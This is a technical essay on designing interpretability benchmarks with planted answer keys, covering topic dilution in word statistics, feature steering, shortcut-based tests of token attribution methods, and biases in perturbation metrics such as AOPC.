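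The feature method recovered the planted pairs, but a language model that read all 1,000 texts found them only sometimes. Its answer changed when the researchers shuffled the texts, even though they had set it to always choose the most probable token. Tests of a language model on such data should therefore use several orderings of the texts.

The planted correlations are rare, nearly perfect, and between things with unrelated descriptions, which is exactly the kind that NPMI picks out. Suppose instead that a fifth of the texts were Croatian, and that emojis appeared in 30% of those and 10% of the others. This correlation would be far more widespread, but its NPMI would be only 0.27, well below the cut-off of 0.6 that Jiang and colleagues give as an example for real data. The test shows that the method can find rare, strong correlations, but gives little evidence about how well it finds loose,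 common ones.

### How a topic change reaches single words

A method that reports tokens can find a change of topic only through the words that come with it, and each word carries only part of the change. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the shares of on-topic texts in the two groups. A word occurs in a share $p_A$ of on-topic texts and a share $p_B$ of the others. In a group with topic share $s$, the share of texts containing the word (its document frequency) is

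$$f = s\,p_A + (1-s)\,p_B$$

Subtracting one group from the other gives

$$f_2 - f_1 = (s_2 - s_1)(p_A - p_B)$$

Suppose that hospital stories go from 50% of the texts to 80%, and that "patient" occurs in 60% of hospital stories and 5% of other stories. This 30-point shift in topic raises the word's document frequency by only 16.5 points, from 32.5% to 49%. With 200 texts per group, the two-proportion test gives a $z$ of about 3.4 for the word, compared with 6.3 for the topic if a method could measure it directly. A method that relies on "patient" therefore needs about 3.5 times as many texts for equally strong evidence.

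"Patient" is also an unusually good word. The table uses the same change of topic and 200 texts per group. The rates for the other words are invented but plausible.

| Word | In hospital stories | In other stories | Group 1 | Group 2 | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| patient | 60% | 5% | 32.5% | 49.0% | 3.4 |
| nurse | 30% | 2% | 16.0% | 24.4% | 2.1 |
| stethoscope | 8% | 0% | 4.0% | 6.4% | 1.1 |
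| well | 50% | 45% | 47.5% | 49.0% | 0.3 |

"Stethoscope" identifies the topic perfectly whenever it occurs, but it occurs too rarely to help. "Nurse" is hard to distinguish from chance, because about 36 of every 1,000 words with no real difference would have a $z$ at least as far from zero. A topic change is therefore a hard test for methods that judge words one at a time, even when the change would be obvious to a reader. Methods that combine words or judge each text as a whole are affected much less.

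The formula assumes that on-topic texts are the same in both groups apart from their number, and likewise the off-topic ones. A designer can make this true by generating one pool of hospital stories and one pool of other stories, and then mixing them in different proportions. If each group instead has its own prompt, the rates themselves may change. Writing $\Delta p_A$ and $\Delta p_B$ for those changes, and keeping the rates of group 1 in the first term, the difference becomes

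$$f_2 - f_1 = (s_2 - s_1)(p_A - p_B) + s_2\,\Delta p_A + (1-s_2)\,\Delta p_B$$

The last two terms contain every side effect of the prompt. They can be larger than the first.

### Which words name a topic?

Suppose the planted difference is "more of the stories are about hospitals" and a method reports {patient}, {nurse} and {she}. All three may be real differences, but the designer has to decide whether they count as correct answers.

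The obvious way is to write a list of hospital words. This is quick but arbitrary, because a method can lose marks for reporting "ward" if the designer didn't think to include it.

The designer can build a better list by taking a large separate sample of on-topic and off-topic texts, measuring $p_A$ and $p_B$ for every word, and using the formula to predict which words should differ detectably in the test. As with the rarest email phrases, which words belong in the key depends on the size of the test. With 200 texts per group and a threshold of 3, only "patient" qualifies from the table above. With 2,000 texts per group, "stethoscope" would also qualify, at 3.4.

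An answer key built from word counts still includes words that don't identify the topic. If hospital stories have more female characters, "she" belongs on the key, even though it doesn't suggest a hospital. A second score should therefore measure whether the explanation identifies the topic. For example, a reader could see a method's first ten tokens, or its one-sentence explanation, and choose among the 14 topics of SynD5. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. The score depends on how similar the topics are, so every method must be tested with the same choices.

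Answers written as sentences pose a similar problem, because a judge has to decide how close is close enough. Zhong and colleagues had Claude compare each answer with the true one and scored the results in two ways. The figures below are for GPT-4 proposing the descriptions. "Check" is the stage that tests each description against the texts.

| System | Same meaning | Same or related meaning |
|---|---|---|
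| Goal and check | 27% | 53% |
| Check only | 15% | 43% |
| Goal only | 8% | 24% |
| Neither | 5% | 24% |

Accepting related answers nearly doubles the best system's score and removes the benefit of the goal when there is no check. In one example from the judge's instructions, the true topic is a sports team recruiting new members. An answer about sports counts only as "related", so the stricter rule marks it wrong, even though "sports" would distinguish these texts from a group about celebrity love stories.

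Jiang and colleagues gave their grader very similar instructions, and the examples include the same pair of sports topics, but with "yes" as the correct grade. The same answer can therefore get no credit in one test and full credit in the other.

Zhong and colleagues made a second version of the test from New York Times articles, with broad topics such as politics and arts as one dimension and places as the other. GPT-4 with the goal and the check scored 55% on this version under the strict rule, against 27% on SynD5. The texts differ in other ways too, but the broader topics probably explain part of the gap, because they leave less room for an answer that is true but too general.

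### Sampling from a grammar

A designer can avoid these judgements by using synthetic data instead of natural language. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) used data generated by a machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. From each state the machine can move to ten others, chosen at random in advance, with probability 0.1 each. A text is a run of states written in digits, so the states 18, 00 and 39 become 1 8 0 0 3 9. A model that learns to predict these digits has to keep track of the state, and the designer knows the state at every token.

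Planting an internal latent suits feature descriptions very well, because a claim such as "active on the 0 of state 40" is right or wrong without a judge having to interpret it. Tamkin and colleagues trained a small language model in which each layer passes on only a few entries, called codes, from a fixed list. The codes they matched to states had an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons at the same recall.

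They also checked that the model uses these codes. At 500 random points, they replaced the code for the current state with the code for another state and measured how far the next-token prediction moved towards what would follow that other state. Replacing the codes in all the relevant layers moved the predictions most of the way. Replacing them in one layer had much less effect, so a designer who tested only one layer might have wrongly concluded that the model does not use the state.

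A model may not have learned the grammar, even if we know it. Without codes, the model made a legal move 96.8% of the time. The version the researchers analysed most closely did so only 63.7% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. More than a third of its moves broke the rules, and an answer key based on the rules may be wrong about the model in those cases.

The same data can be useless for token patterns. Suppose one group of texts moves from state 18 to state 39 three times as often as the other. The texts are 128 digits long, so nearly every text contains all ten digits, and every possible set of digits is about equally common in both groups. The designer knows the planted difference exactly, but no token pattern can express it. A pattern such as {18, 39} could appear only if the designer gave each state its own token.

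### Turning a latent up while the model writes

Steering changes the model's internal state and leaves the prompt alone. In the simplest version, the designer takes the activations $h$ at some layer and adds a multiple of a direction $d$:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

The direction might come from one feature of a sparse autoencoder, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. The designer uses the same prompts to generate one group of texts with steering and one without.

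Steering a model through its internal state is older than sparse autoencoders for language models. In *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues nudged the model's internal state before each token to make a chosen property more likely. For topics, they raised the combined probability of a list of words. A designer who plants "space" by promoting "planet", "orbit" and "galaxy" can use that list as an answer key, but the planted difference is close to a word difference. Tamkin and colleagues instead looked for codes that were active on texts about a topic, such as dragons, and switched them on at every step to make the model write about it.

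The code bottleneck itself makes the model slightly worse at predicting text. On Wikipedia articles, the larger of the two models that Tamkin and colleagues steered predicted 46.7% of tokens correctly, compared with 50.5% for the same model without codes. The unsteered group must therefore also come from the model with codes, or the two groups will differ because of the bottleneck as well as the steering.

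A more serious problem is that turning a feature up may not plant the concept that activates it. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the texts that activate each of 215 features with the tokens that become more likely when someone turns the feature up. The two matched in meaning for only 29% of the features. For 64%, they were related but different. One feature responds to tourism, but turning it up promotes place names such as Malibu and Kauai, so a designer who steers with it and writes "tourism" in the answer key has probably written the wrong answer. For the remaining 7%, they found no connection, as with a feature that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". These percentages are rough, since two researchers who sorted 40 features into these categories agreed on only 70% of them.

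The answer key should therefore come from the effect on the output. Liu and colleagues measure how well a description fits that effect with an output score. They turn the feature up in a text that activates it and record the change in each token's logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability. They keep the 30 tokens that rise most and the 30 that fall most, and a language model marks the tokens that fit the description. The score is

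$$S_{\text{out}} = \frac{\text{total rise of matching tokens} - \text{total fall of matching tokens}}{\text{total rise of all kept tokens}}$$

An earlier version of the score was easy to game because it was the share of the ten tokens that rose most that fitted the description. A description vague enough to fit every token therefore got full marks. For example, steering might raise "cute" by 2.0, "lovely" by 1.5 and "small" by 0.5, and lower "fierce" by 1.0 and "angry" by 0.6.

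| Description | Earlier score | Present score |
|---|---|---|
| affectionate words | 2/3 = 0.67 | 3.5/4 = 0.88 |
| adjectives | 3/3 = 1.00 | (4 − 1.6)/4 = 0.60 |

The earlier score gives too high a rating to "adjectives", an almost uninformative explanation. The present score rates this explanation lower because it also covers tokens whose logits fell. A later revision adjusted the steering strength for each feature because logit changes vary in size between features and layers.

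The score can still be gamed with a broad description, which loses marks only if it covers tokens that fell. If the steering had suppressed only punctuation, "adjectives" would again get full marks. Rises and falls in single tokens are also poor evidence for some effects. A feature that makes the model's sentences shorter or more formal may shift hundreds of tokens slightly, so a list of 30 would miss most of the change.

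### When a word list decides whether steering worked

The output score concerns the next token, but a designer needs to know whether whole texts changed. The easiest check is to count words from a list, or to run a classifier that depends on such words. This can turn a topic difference into a word difference without the designer noticing.

Suppose the designer keeps a hospital story only if it contains "patient" or "nurse". If the two words occur independently, 72% of the stories pass, and "patient" occurs in 83% of those, up from 60% before filtering. With the same shares of hospital stories and 200 texts per group, the $z$ for "patient" rises from 3.4 to 4.7. The filter helps token methods because it removes the stories they would have found hardest, such as one about a surgeon's night shift that uses neither word. The designer would then report that token methods are good at finding topics,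 even though the filter had made the test easier for them.

Word counts can also pass meaningless texts. For example, a text that repeats "Malibu" forty times scores high on a count of place names. On Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, Liu and colleagues found that steered texts got worse beyond a steering strength of 2, and that at strengths of 3 or more they consisted mostly of repeated tokens.

They compared two rules for choosing the strength. The first, from Arad and colleagues, divides the frequency in the text of the 20 tokens the feature most favours by the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts it. The second, from the public steering benchmark AxBench, uses a language model to grade each text on presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency, then takes the harmonic mean of the grades, which is close to zero if any one grade is.

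On new instructions, the strengths chosen by word counts earned an average grade of 0.105, compared with 0.140 for those chosen by the judge. Liu and colleagues note that some of this gap is to be expected, because the same kind of judge did the final grading. They also suspect that the word-count rule suits larger models better, since it allows very high strengths. Perplexity may not protect against repetition either, because repetitive text is easy to predict.

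I think a judge that reads the whole text is still the better check, but a designer should try more than one judge. Liu and colleagues note that judges differ in how they treat repetitive or half-steered texts, and that this could change which method scores best.

### Checking the topic or tone, and what came with it

The most useful manipulation check for a topic is to label a random sample of texts from each group, without telling the judge which group a text came from. The judge should not be the model that wrote the texts or one of the methods under test. The labels give the shares $s_1$ and $s_2$ that the model produced, which may be far from those the designer asked for. If 50% of the texts in one group and 80% in the other are labelled as on the topic, with 100 texts sampled per group, the true difference could still be about 12 points larger or smaller than the observed 30.

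The judge's mistakes shrink the observed difference in the same way that words do. If the judge recognises 90% of hospital stories but also marks 10% of the others as hospital stories, a true change from 50% to 80% will be measured as a change from 50% to 74%. This follows from the dilution formula, with 0.9 and 0.1 in place of $p_A$ and $p_B$. The designer can estimate both rates by labelling some texts by hand, then correct the observed difference by dividing it by the difference between the rates, which is 0.8 here.

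Tone needs a different check, because it comes in degrees. Chatbots are usually friendly already, so an instruction to be friendly may change very little. A judge can read two answers to the same question, one from each group and in random order, and choose the friendlier one. If it picks the supposedly friendlier group only about half the time, there is no difference in friendliness to explain. A trait that a designer has tried to train into a model needs the same check, because it may never appear in the texts.

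Planting a difference can also change the texts in ways the designer did not intend, most often in length. Suppose a word occurs on average once every 500 tokens, whatever the topic. About 18% of texts with 100 tokens will contain it, and about 33% of texts with 200 tokens. With 200 texts per group, that difference alone gives a $z$ of 3.4, as large as the effect of the topic on "patient". If a prompt or a steered feature doubles the length of the texts, hundreds of ordinary words will differ between the groups, and a method that correctly reports them will be scored as wrong because they are not in the answer key. The designer can choose pairs of texts with similar lengths, or cut all texts to the same length and then repeat the check on what is left.

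Steering can damage fluency as well as plant the intended difference. If only the steered texts contain repetitions and broken sentences, "the second group is garbled" is a true explanation, and possibly the most obvious one. Steering the other group equally strongly towards something unrelated makes the damage more similar in both groups. For prompts, the equivalent is to give both groups an instruction of the same form, such as "write about a hospital" and "write about a school". If only one group gets an instruction, phrases such as "Here is a story about" may be the clearest difference between them.

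Style and topic also tend to change together. Changing the tone from casual to academic, for example, often replaces mentions of weekends with mentions of research and evidence. Jiang and colleagues avoided this in a further test by generating 960 news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style. The task was to group the paragraphs along one of these dimensions, but the standard text-similarity methods they used for comparison grouped them by topic. A test of style that doesn't control for topic may therefore measure how well a method finds topics. To prevent this, the designer can fix the list of topics and have the model write about each one in both styles, so that every topic occurs equally often in each group.

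## Planting cues to test scores on input tokens

Changing the texts is enough to set the correct answer for a token pattern, because the pattern describes the texts. Token scores describe what one model did with one input, so the designer must also make a model depend on the planted word. The designer usually does this by training the model on data in which the word predicts the label, and must then confirm that the model depends on the word.

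### The shortcut protocol

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, worked out a protocol for this with a developer debugging a text classifier in mind. Classifiers often learn shortcuts, rules that hold in the training data but would fail on slightly different data. For example, some sentiment classifiers largely ignore the rest of a film review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The developer would want the token scores to point to the rating.

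The protocol has six steps.

1. **Choose a type of shortcut,** such as a single token that determines the label.
2. **Make synthetic examples.** The designer picks ordinary texts at random, inserts the shortcut tokens at random positions and sets the label as the shortcut dictates, whatever the text says. These examples make the training data 20% larger. A separate test set consists entirely of such texts.
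3. **Train two models** of the same design, one on the mixed data and one on the original data.
4. **Check that the first model relies on the shortcut.**
5. **Run the scoring methods** on the synthetic test texts.
6. **Count how often the shortcut tokens get the highest scores.**

The researchers tried three types of shortcut. The tokens #0 and #1 are artificial and never occur in the original data, so no ordinary text contradicts the rule.

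| Shortcut | Rule | Tokens in the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | #0 means label 0, #1 means label 1 | 1 |
| Token in context | #0 or #1 sets the label, but only if a special context token is also present | 2 |
| Ordered pair | Both #0 and #1 are present, and the one that comes first sets the label | 2 |

For the two-token shortcuts, they also put one of the tokens into some ordinary training texts without changing the label. A model that reacted to that token alone would get many of these texts wrong.

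In the step 4 check, the model trained on the mixed data should label nearly all the synthetic test texts correctly, which means it has learned the shortcut. The model trained on the original data should get about half of them right, which means nothing else in the texts reveals the label. Over nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, the models trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7%, and the models trained on the original data all scored 50%. Learning the shortcut lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the three shortcuts.

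Two measures compare the scores with the key. Precision at $k$ takes the $k$ highest-scoring tokens of each text $x$ in the test set $D$, where $k$ is the number of shortcut tokens:

$$\text{precision@}k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{key}(x)|}{k}$$

Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all the shortcut tokens. If the key is {#0, #1} and a method ranks the tokens "#0, great, the, #1", its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 4. The best possible rank for a two-token shortcut is 2.

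### How the ranking of methods changed

Bastings and colleagues tested BERT, a 2018 model with about 110 million parameters, and an LSTM, an older type of network with about 5 million. Both learned to classify film reviews and Wikipedia comments. Current language models are far larger and write text instead of labelling it, so the results are of little help in choosing a method for them. The results are still useful for understanding the test.

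The simplest method they tried uses the gradient, which measures how steeply the output responds to a tiny change in a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token. The gradient is also a list of numbers, so the user has to reduce it to a single number, for example by taking its length or mean. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the embedding and adds up the results. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over many steps between the real input and a baseline that is supposed to contain no information. LIME hides random subsets of the tokens, records the model's outputs, and fits a linear model to them.

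The table gives the precision on short film reviews, which average 20 tokens.

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
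| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder-token baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Four methods score perfectly on the LSTM with a single-token shortcut, so a designer who tested only that case could not tell them apart. The two-token shortcuts separate them, but the ranking depends on the shortcut. Integrated gradients with a placeholder baseline is the best of the four on the context shortcut and the worst on the ordered pair. The gaps are wider on longer texts: on film reviews about ten times as long, gradient × input still scored perfectly on the single token with the LSTM but fell to 0.35 on the context shortcut.

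The choice of model matters just as much. The length of the gradient was the best method for BERT on almost every dataset and shortcut, but for the LSTM it found only about half of the tokens in most two-token tests. Some researchers had dismissed the method, despite its success on BERT, because it can't tell tokens that support a prediction from tokens that count against it.

Some minor settings also had large effects. Taking the mean of the gradient instead of its length cut precision on BERT by more than half, probably because positive and negative numbers cancel. For example, a gradient of (3, −3) has a length of 4.2 but a mean of zero. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used means, had found single-token shortcuts in only 12–13% of cases. Raising the number of steps in integrated gradients from 100 to 1,000 changed almost nothing. A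 test that runs each method in only one configuration may therefore be measuring differences between configurations rather than between methods. All these figures come from one training run per model, so small gaps in the table are weak evidence of a real difference.

The test also puts some methods at a disadvantage because it ranks tokens from most to least supportive of the prediction, which places tokens with strongly negative scores at the bottom. In the long reviews, both tokens of the context shortcut were found by rank 212 on average with gradient × input on the LSTM, compared with rank 161 in a random order. To do so much worse than chance, the method must have ranked one of the tokens near the bottom, most likely by giving it a large negative score. A developer who looked at the highlights in colour might well have noticed that token. Methods that report only positive scores can't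 be penalised in this way, so a designer should repeat the ranking using absolute scores.

### A planted cue need not be the cause

High accuracy on the synthetic test set shows that something in the planted cue determines the model's answer. If the cue has several parts, the model may still be using only some of them.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *AttributionLab* with an image network trained on just two images, one per class. The first had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge, and the second had a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The designer of such a dataset would list both objects in the answer key. The network classified both images correctly. When the researchers showed it each object separately, it classified both edge objects correctly but only one of the two central objects. A faithful method would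 have highlighted the edge object and been marked down for leaving out the central one.

Two training images are too few to show how often this happens in practice. The split test also shows only that the edge object is enough by itself and the central one is not. That is weaker than the researchers' conclusion that the network ignored the centre completely. But even one example shows that perfect accuracy does not validate an answer key.

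The context shortcut has the same gap. Every text in the synthetic test set contains both the context token and either #0 or #1, so a model that used only #0 or #1 would still score 100%. The designer can check for this by testing each part of the shortcut separately.

| Tokens in the text | If the model uses both tokens | If it ignores the context token |
|---|---|---|
| #0 or #1, with the context token | Shortcut sets the label | Shortcut sets the label |
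| #0 or #1 alone | The review sets the label | #0 or #1 sets the label |
| Context token alone | The review sets the label | The review sets the label |

Only the second row distinguishes the two models. If the designer assigns #0 and #1 at random, a BERT model that uses both tokens should classify these short reviews with roughly its usual accuracy of 93%, while one that ignores the context token would be right about half the time. Bastings and colleagues report accuracy for texts with the full shortcut and for texts with no special tokens.

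The paper's other results help show whether a low score comes from the method or from the answer key. On Wikipedia comments, the gradient's length had a precision of only 0.54 on the context shortcut with the LSTM. This could mean that the model used only one token and the method correctly identified it. But a version of LIME that deletes tokens reached 0.96 on the same model, and it could hardly have ranked the context token so high if deleting that token had made no difference to the output. The low score was therefore due to the gradient method. On the long film reviews, however, no method scored above 0.73 with the LSTM, and some of that shortfall may be due to the key.

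Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the network's weights by hand instead of training it. The network counts the pixels of certain colours and outputs the most common one. By construction, every pixel of those colours affects the output, and by the same amount. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, so it is similar in size to a small trained one.

Because the answer key is certain, they could trace failures to their causes. Integrated gradients failed their test (an F1 below 0.5) with black as the baseline, but passed when they used the true background colour, a very dark grey. So a method can fail because of a setting that looks harmless. For text, the corresponding setting is the placeholder that stands for a missing word. In the BERT results above, changing the placeholder raised single-token precision from 0.29 to 0.71.

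Zhang and colleagues point out that a hand-built network does not fully resemble a trained one, and they built theirs only for images, without the attention layers that language models use. They therefore take failure on the test to show that a method is not faithful for all networks of this type, but accept that a method may pass and still fail on other networks.

### Cues made of ordinary words

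Artificial tokens such as #0 mean nothing to a model before training, whereas real shortcuts consist of ordinary words, which a pre-trained model already associates with many other words.

*GECOBench* (2024, with a journal version in 2025) uses sentences in male and female versions that differ only in gendered words such as "he" and "she". A BERT model learns to tell the versions apart, so the gendered words are the answer key. The token scores matched this key better when training had adjusted more of BERT's layers, especially the embeddings. This was true even among models that did the task about equally well.

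This result could mean that the methods explain fully trained models more faithfully, or that the models themselves have changed. Suppose "nurse" appears in both versions of a sentence. It can't help the model choose between them, but a model that has kept its pre-trained layers may still lean towards "female" when the word occurs. The model gives the right answer as long as "he" outweighs "nurse". A faithful method should then give "nurse" some of the score, which counts as an error under the key. Further training may weaken the association and bring the model closer to the key without any change in the methods. The designer could separate the two explanations by replacing "nurse" with a neutral word such as "person" and recording how far the model's output moves.

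### Unfaithful method or insensitive test?

A low score can also mean that the test is too weak to detect a faithful method. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, encountered this problem when scoring the features of a sparse autoencoder rather than input tokens. They trained a simple classifier to predict a film review's sentiment from the features active at its last token in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. SHAP then estimated each feature's contribution to the prediction, averaging over combinations of the other features.

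To check these scores, they turned up each of 116 features and measured how much this changed the gap between GPT-2's own logits for "wonderful" and "awful". With the simplest classifier, the size of the SHAP scores had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the size of the effects, and their directions were essentially uncorrelated. These results could mean that SHAP is unfaithful, or that the measurement is too crude to show that it is faithful.

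Xie and Al-Moubayed built 100 minimal pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ in one known respect. For deletions, they took sentences with exactly one word from a list of sentiment words, since a second would preserve the sentiment, and removed that word. For insertions, they took sentences with no listed word and added a clause such as "it was wonderful." at the end.

They first checked that GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction, since otherwise the rest of the test would be meaningless. They then tested whether the features whose activation had changed got higher scores than features chosen at random. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a changed feature outranks an unchanged one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5.

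| Edit | Output moved the right way | SHAP for this sentence | SHAP averaged over many sentences | Classifier weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a word | 77% | 0.520 | 0.509 | 0.503 |
| Insert a clause | 70% | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.610 |

The insertion result is a useful positive control because it confirms that the set-up can show when a method succeeds. The researchers conclude that these methods detect the presence of an influence better than its absence. They suspect that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, changing each too little to detect.

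That may be right, but the two edits also differ in position and wording. An inserted word always comes at the end, right next to the token where the researchers read the activations, while a deleted word can come from anywhere in the sentence. The insertion also adds "it was", so some of the changed features probably respond to the extra clause rather than to sentiment. A fairer comparison would use each deletion pair in both directions, since the original sentence is the shortened one with the word inserted. The position and wording would then be the same for both edits.

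The averaged scores are another reason for caution, because they rank the features in the same order for every sentence yet did exactly as well on insertions as scores computed for each sentence. Every insertion has the same form, so mostly the same features may change each time, and a fixed list would then be enough to do well. Varying the inserted clause would make a fixed list less useful.

Xie and Al-Moubayed did avoid two other sources of construction bias. SHAP compares each input with a background, and they used a fixed one from the training data. If they had used the original sentence as the background for the edited one, the scores would have been proportional to the change in activation, making the test circular. They also picked the unchanged features at random. If they had picked from those with the highest average SHAP scores, as a hard test might seem to require, the averaged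 scores would have been bound to do badly.

### When the answer always comes second

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, built a test for models that write text. HETA, their own scoring method, combines the flow of attention through the model, the curvature of its output and the effect of hiding each token. The test set contains 2,000 paragraphs, each with a story passage, a science passage and a question about the science. In their example, a sentence about a protagonist returning to her village after a storm is followed by one about photosynthesis taking place mainly in the leaves, and the question is where in the plant it takes place. The methods have to explain the first token of the model's answer.

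GPT-4o and GPT-5 each marked the tokens in the science passage that are necessary to answer the question, and the key contains the tokens that both of them marked. The measure, Dependent Sentence Attribution (DSA), rewards scores on the science passage and penalises scores on the story:

$$\text{DSA} = \sum_{i \in S} a_i - \sum_{j \in F} a_j$$

$a_i$ is the score of token $i$, scaled so that the scores over both passages add up to one. The appendix defines $S$ as the marked tokens of the science passage and $F$ as the whole story passage. In the main text, both sets contain the tokens that the method selects as important.

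Both descriptions of the dataset put the story first and the science second, and neither mentions a version with the order swapped. A rule that favours later tokens can therefore score well without any information about the model. In the example, the story passage has 15 words and the science passage has 13. Suppose each word is one token and the key contains "Photosynthesis", "occurs" and "leaves". The table shows what three such rules would score, first if every token in a passage counts and then if only the marked tokens count.

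| Rule | Every token, science second | Every token, science first | Marked tokens, science second | Marked tokens, science first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for all tokens | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| Score rises steadily with position | 0.41 | −0.55 | −0.16 | −0.75 |
| All of the score spread evenly over the second passage | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.23 | −1.00 |

With the published order, the last rule gets a perfect score under the first definition and beats giving every token the same score by 0.66 under the second. If half of the paragraphs had the science first, both position rules would do about as well as equal scores. Swapping the passages is easy. Some real scoring methods favour certain positions, and comparing a method's results between the two orders would also show how much they depend on position.

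It's impossible to work out how much this matters for the published results. HETA's scores are never negative and add up to one, so its DSA can't exceed 1 under either definition. But the reported values range from 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA and from 3.35 to 3.78 for the runner-up, ReAgent. The table must use some other scale, so it's hard to say what a lead of one point means.

A bigger worry is that the models may not have needed the science passage. A large language model has probably read thousands of times that photosynthesis takes place in the leaves. If it answers from memory, the question may matter more than anything in the passage, and a faithful method should give the passage a low score. GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked what a reader would need to answer the question, so their labels are the same kind of evidence as human annotations. Their high agreement (an F1 of 0.91) doesn't make the labels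 evidence about the model under test.

The designer can check this with two edits. The first is to remove the science passage and ask the question again. If the model still answers "leaves", the passage wasn't necessary. The second is to change "leaves" to "roots" in the passage. If the answer changes to "roots", the model used the passage, and the changed word belongs on the key. The designer should keep only the passages where the answer changes with the edit, and should repeat the check for each model, because a larger model may be able to answer more of the questions without the passage.

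### Choosing the cue

A single token is the safest cue to plant because it has no parts to check, but it may be too easy to find, given the four perfect scores with the LSTM. A method should pass a single-token test before anyone tries it on harder ones. Cues of several tokens distinguish methods better and are closer to real shortcuts such as "3 out of 10". They also need the tests of separate parts described above. Without those tests, finding only half of the cue shouldn't count against a method.

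The designer should vary the cue's position unless position is what is being tested. If the cue always comes at the end, a rule that always picks the last token is right every time. If the designer inserts a single cue at random in a text of 20 tokens, the same rule is right 5% of the time. Random insertion can produce odd sentences, which matters little for #0 but more for ordinary words. For ordinary words, the designer can write templates with the cue near the start, middle and end, and report the results for each position separately.

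The choice between a natural and an artificial word depends on which errors the designer can tolerate. An artificial token gives a cleaner answer key, but it is conspicuous. In the synthetic test sets of Bastings and colleagues, every special token is part of the shortcut, so a program that lists the special tokens would score perfectly on all nine tests without using the model. The designer can fix this by adding another special token, say #7, to both the training and the test texts, equally often with each label. A method that reports #7 is reacting to strange tokens rather than to what determines the output. Natural words are less conspicuous, but they have associations from pre-training and usually have counterexamples in the data. Bastings and colleagues note that an existing word will work if the designer removes the counterexamples. For example, if "not" is meant to signal a negative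 review, no positive review can contain it.

Redundant cues are the hardest to score. Even a single planted token can be redundant, because the review's own sentiment agrees with the label the token determines about half of the time. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated their test on texts in which the shortcut always contradicted the original label, and got very similar results. Two planted cues cause more trouble. If "frankly" and "honestly" both appear in every negative training review, the model may learn to use one or both, and the designer has to test it on texts that contain only one. If either word is enough by itself, removing one changes little while the other remains, so a method that removes one token at a time may score both near zero even though together they determine the label. In that case, the answer key should accept either word, and the designer should report these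 texts separately from those with a single cue.

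## Deleting and replacing tokens as a test

Planting a cue requires training a new model, and a scoring method that explains the new model well may still fail on the model a designer wants to understand. For this reason, most researchers instead remove or replace the tokens that a method ranks highest and measure how much the model's output changes. If those tokens mattered, the change should be large.

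The usual measure is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, define it as

$$\text{AOPC}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,p(\hat y_i \mid x_i) - p(\hat y_i \mid \tilde x_i^{(k)})\,\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $N$ texts, $\hat y_i$ is the label the model predicts for it, and $\tilde x_i^{(k)}$ is the same text with the highest-scoring $k$% of its tokens edited. If the probability of the predicted label falls from 0.9 to 0.4 for one review and from 0.8 to 0.7 for another, the AOPC over the two reviews is 0.3. Many researchers average the result over several values of $k$.

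Two related measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, often appear alongside it. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) uses both. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after removing the top tokens, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only the top tokens, so a low value is good.

### The test is itself a scoring method

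If the edit deletes a single token, the AOPC is the average drop caused by deleting the token that a method ranks first. Leave-one-out, one of the oldest scoring methods, scores every token by this drop. Its top token is always the one with the largest drop, so no other method can score a higher AOPC.

Ju and colleagues conclude that the test measures how similar two scoring methods are, not whether either is faithful. This goes a little too far, because the drop is a real effect on the model's output. But one particular edit causes that drop, and a method that uses a similar edit has an advantage.

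They demonstrated this with three scoring methods and a BERT model that classifies film reviews. Leave-one-out deletes the word being scored. Marg replaces it with words that are likely in that position according to a language model. HEDGE keeps a word or phrase and replaces everything else with padding, a filler token normally used only to make texts equally long. Higher values are better in every column.

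| Method | Delete top words | Replace top words with likely ones | Pad unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles it. The third column is weaker evidence about the choice of filler, because that test also changes which words the researchers edit. Marg leads by only 0.013 in the second column.

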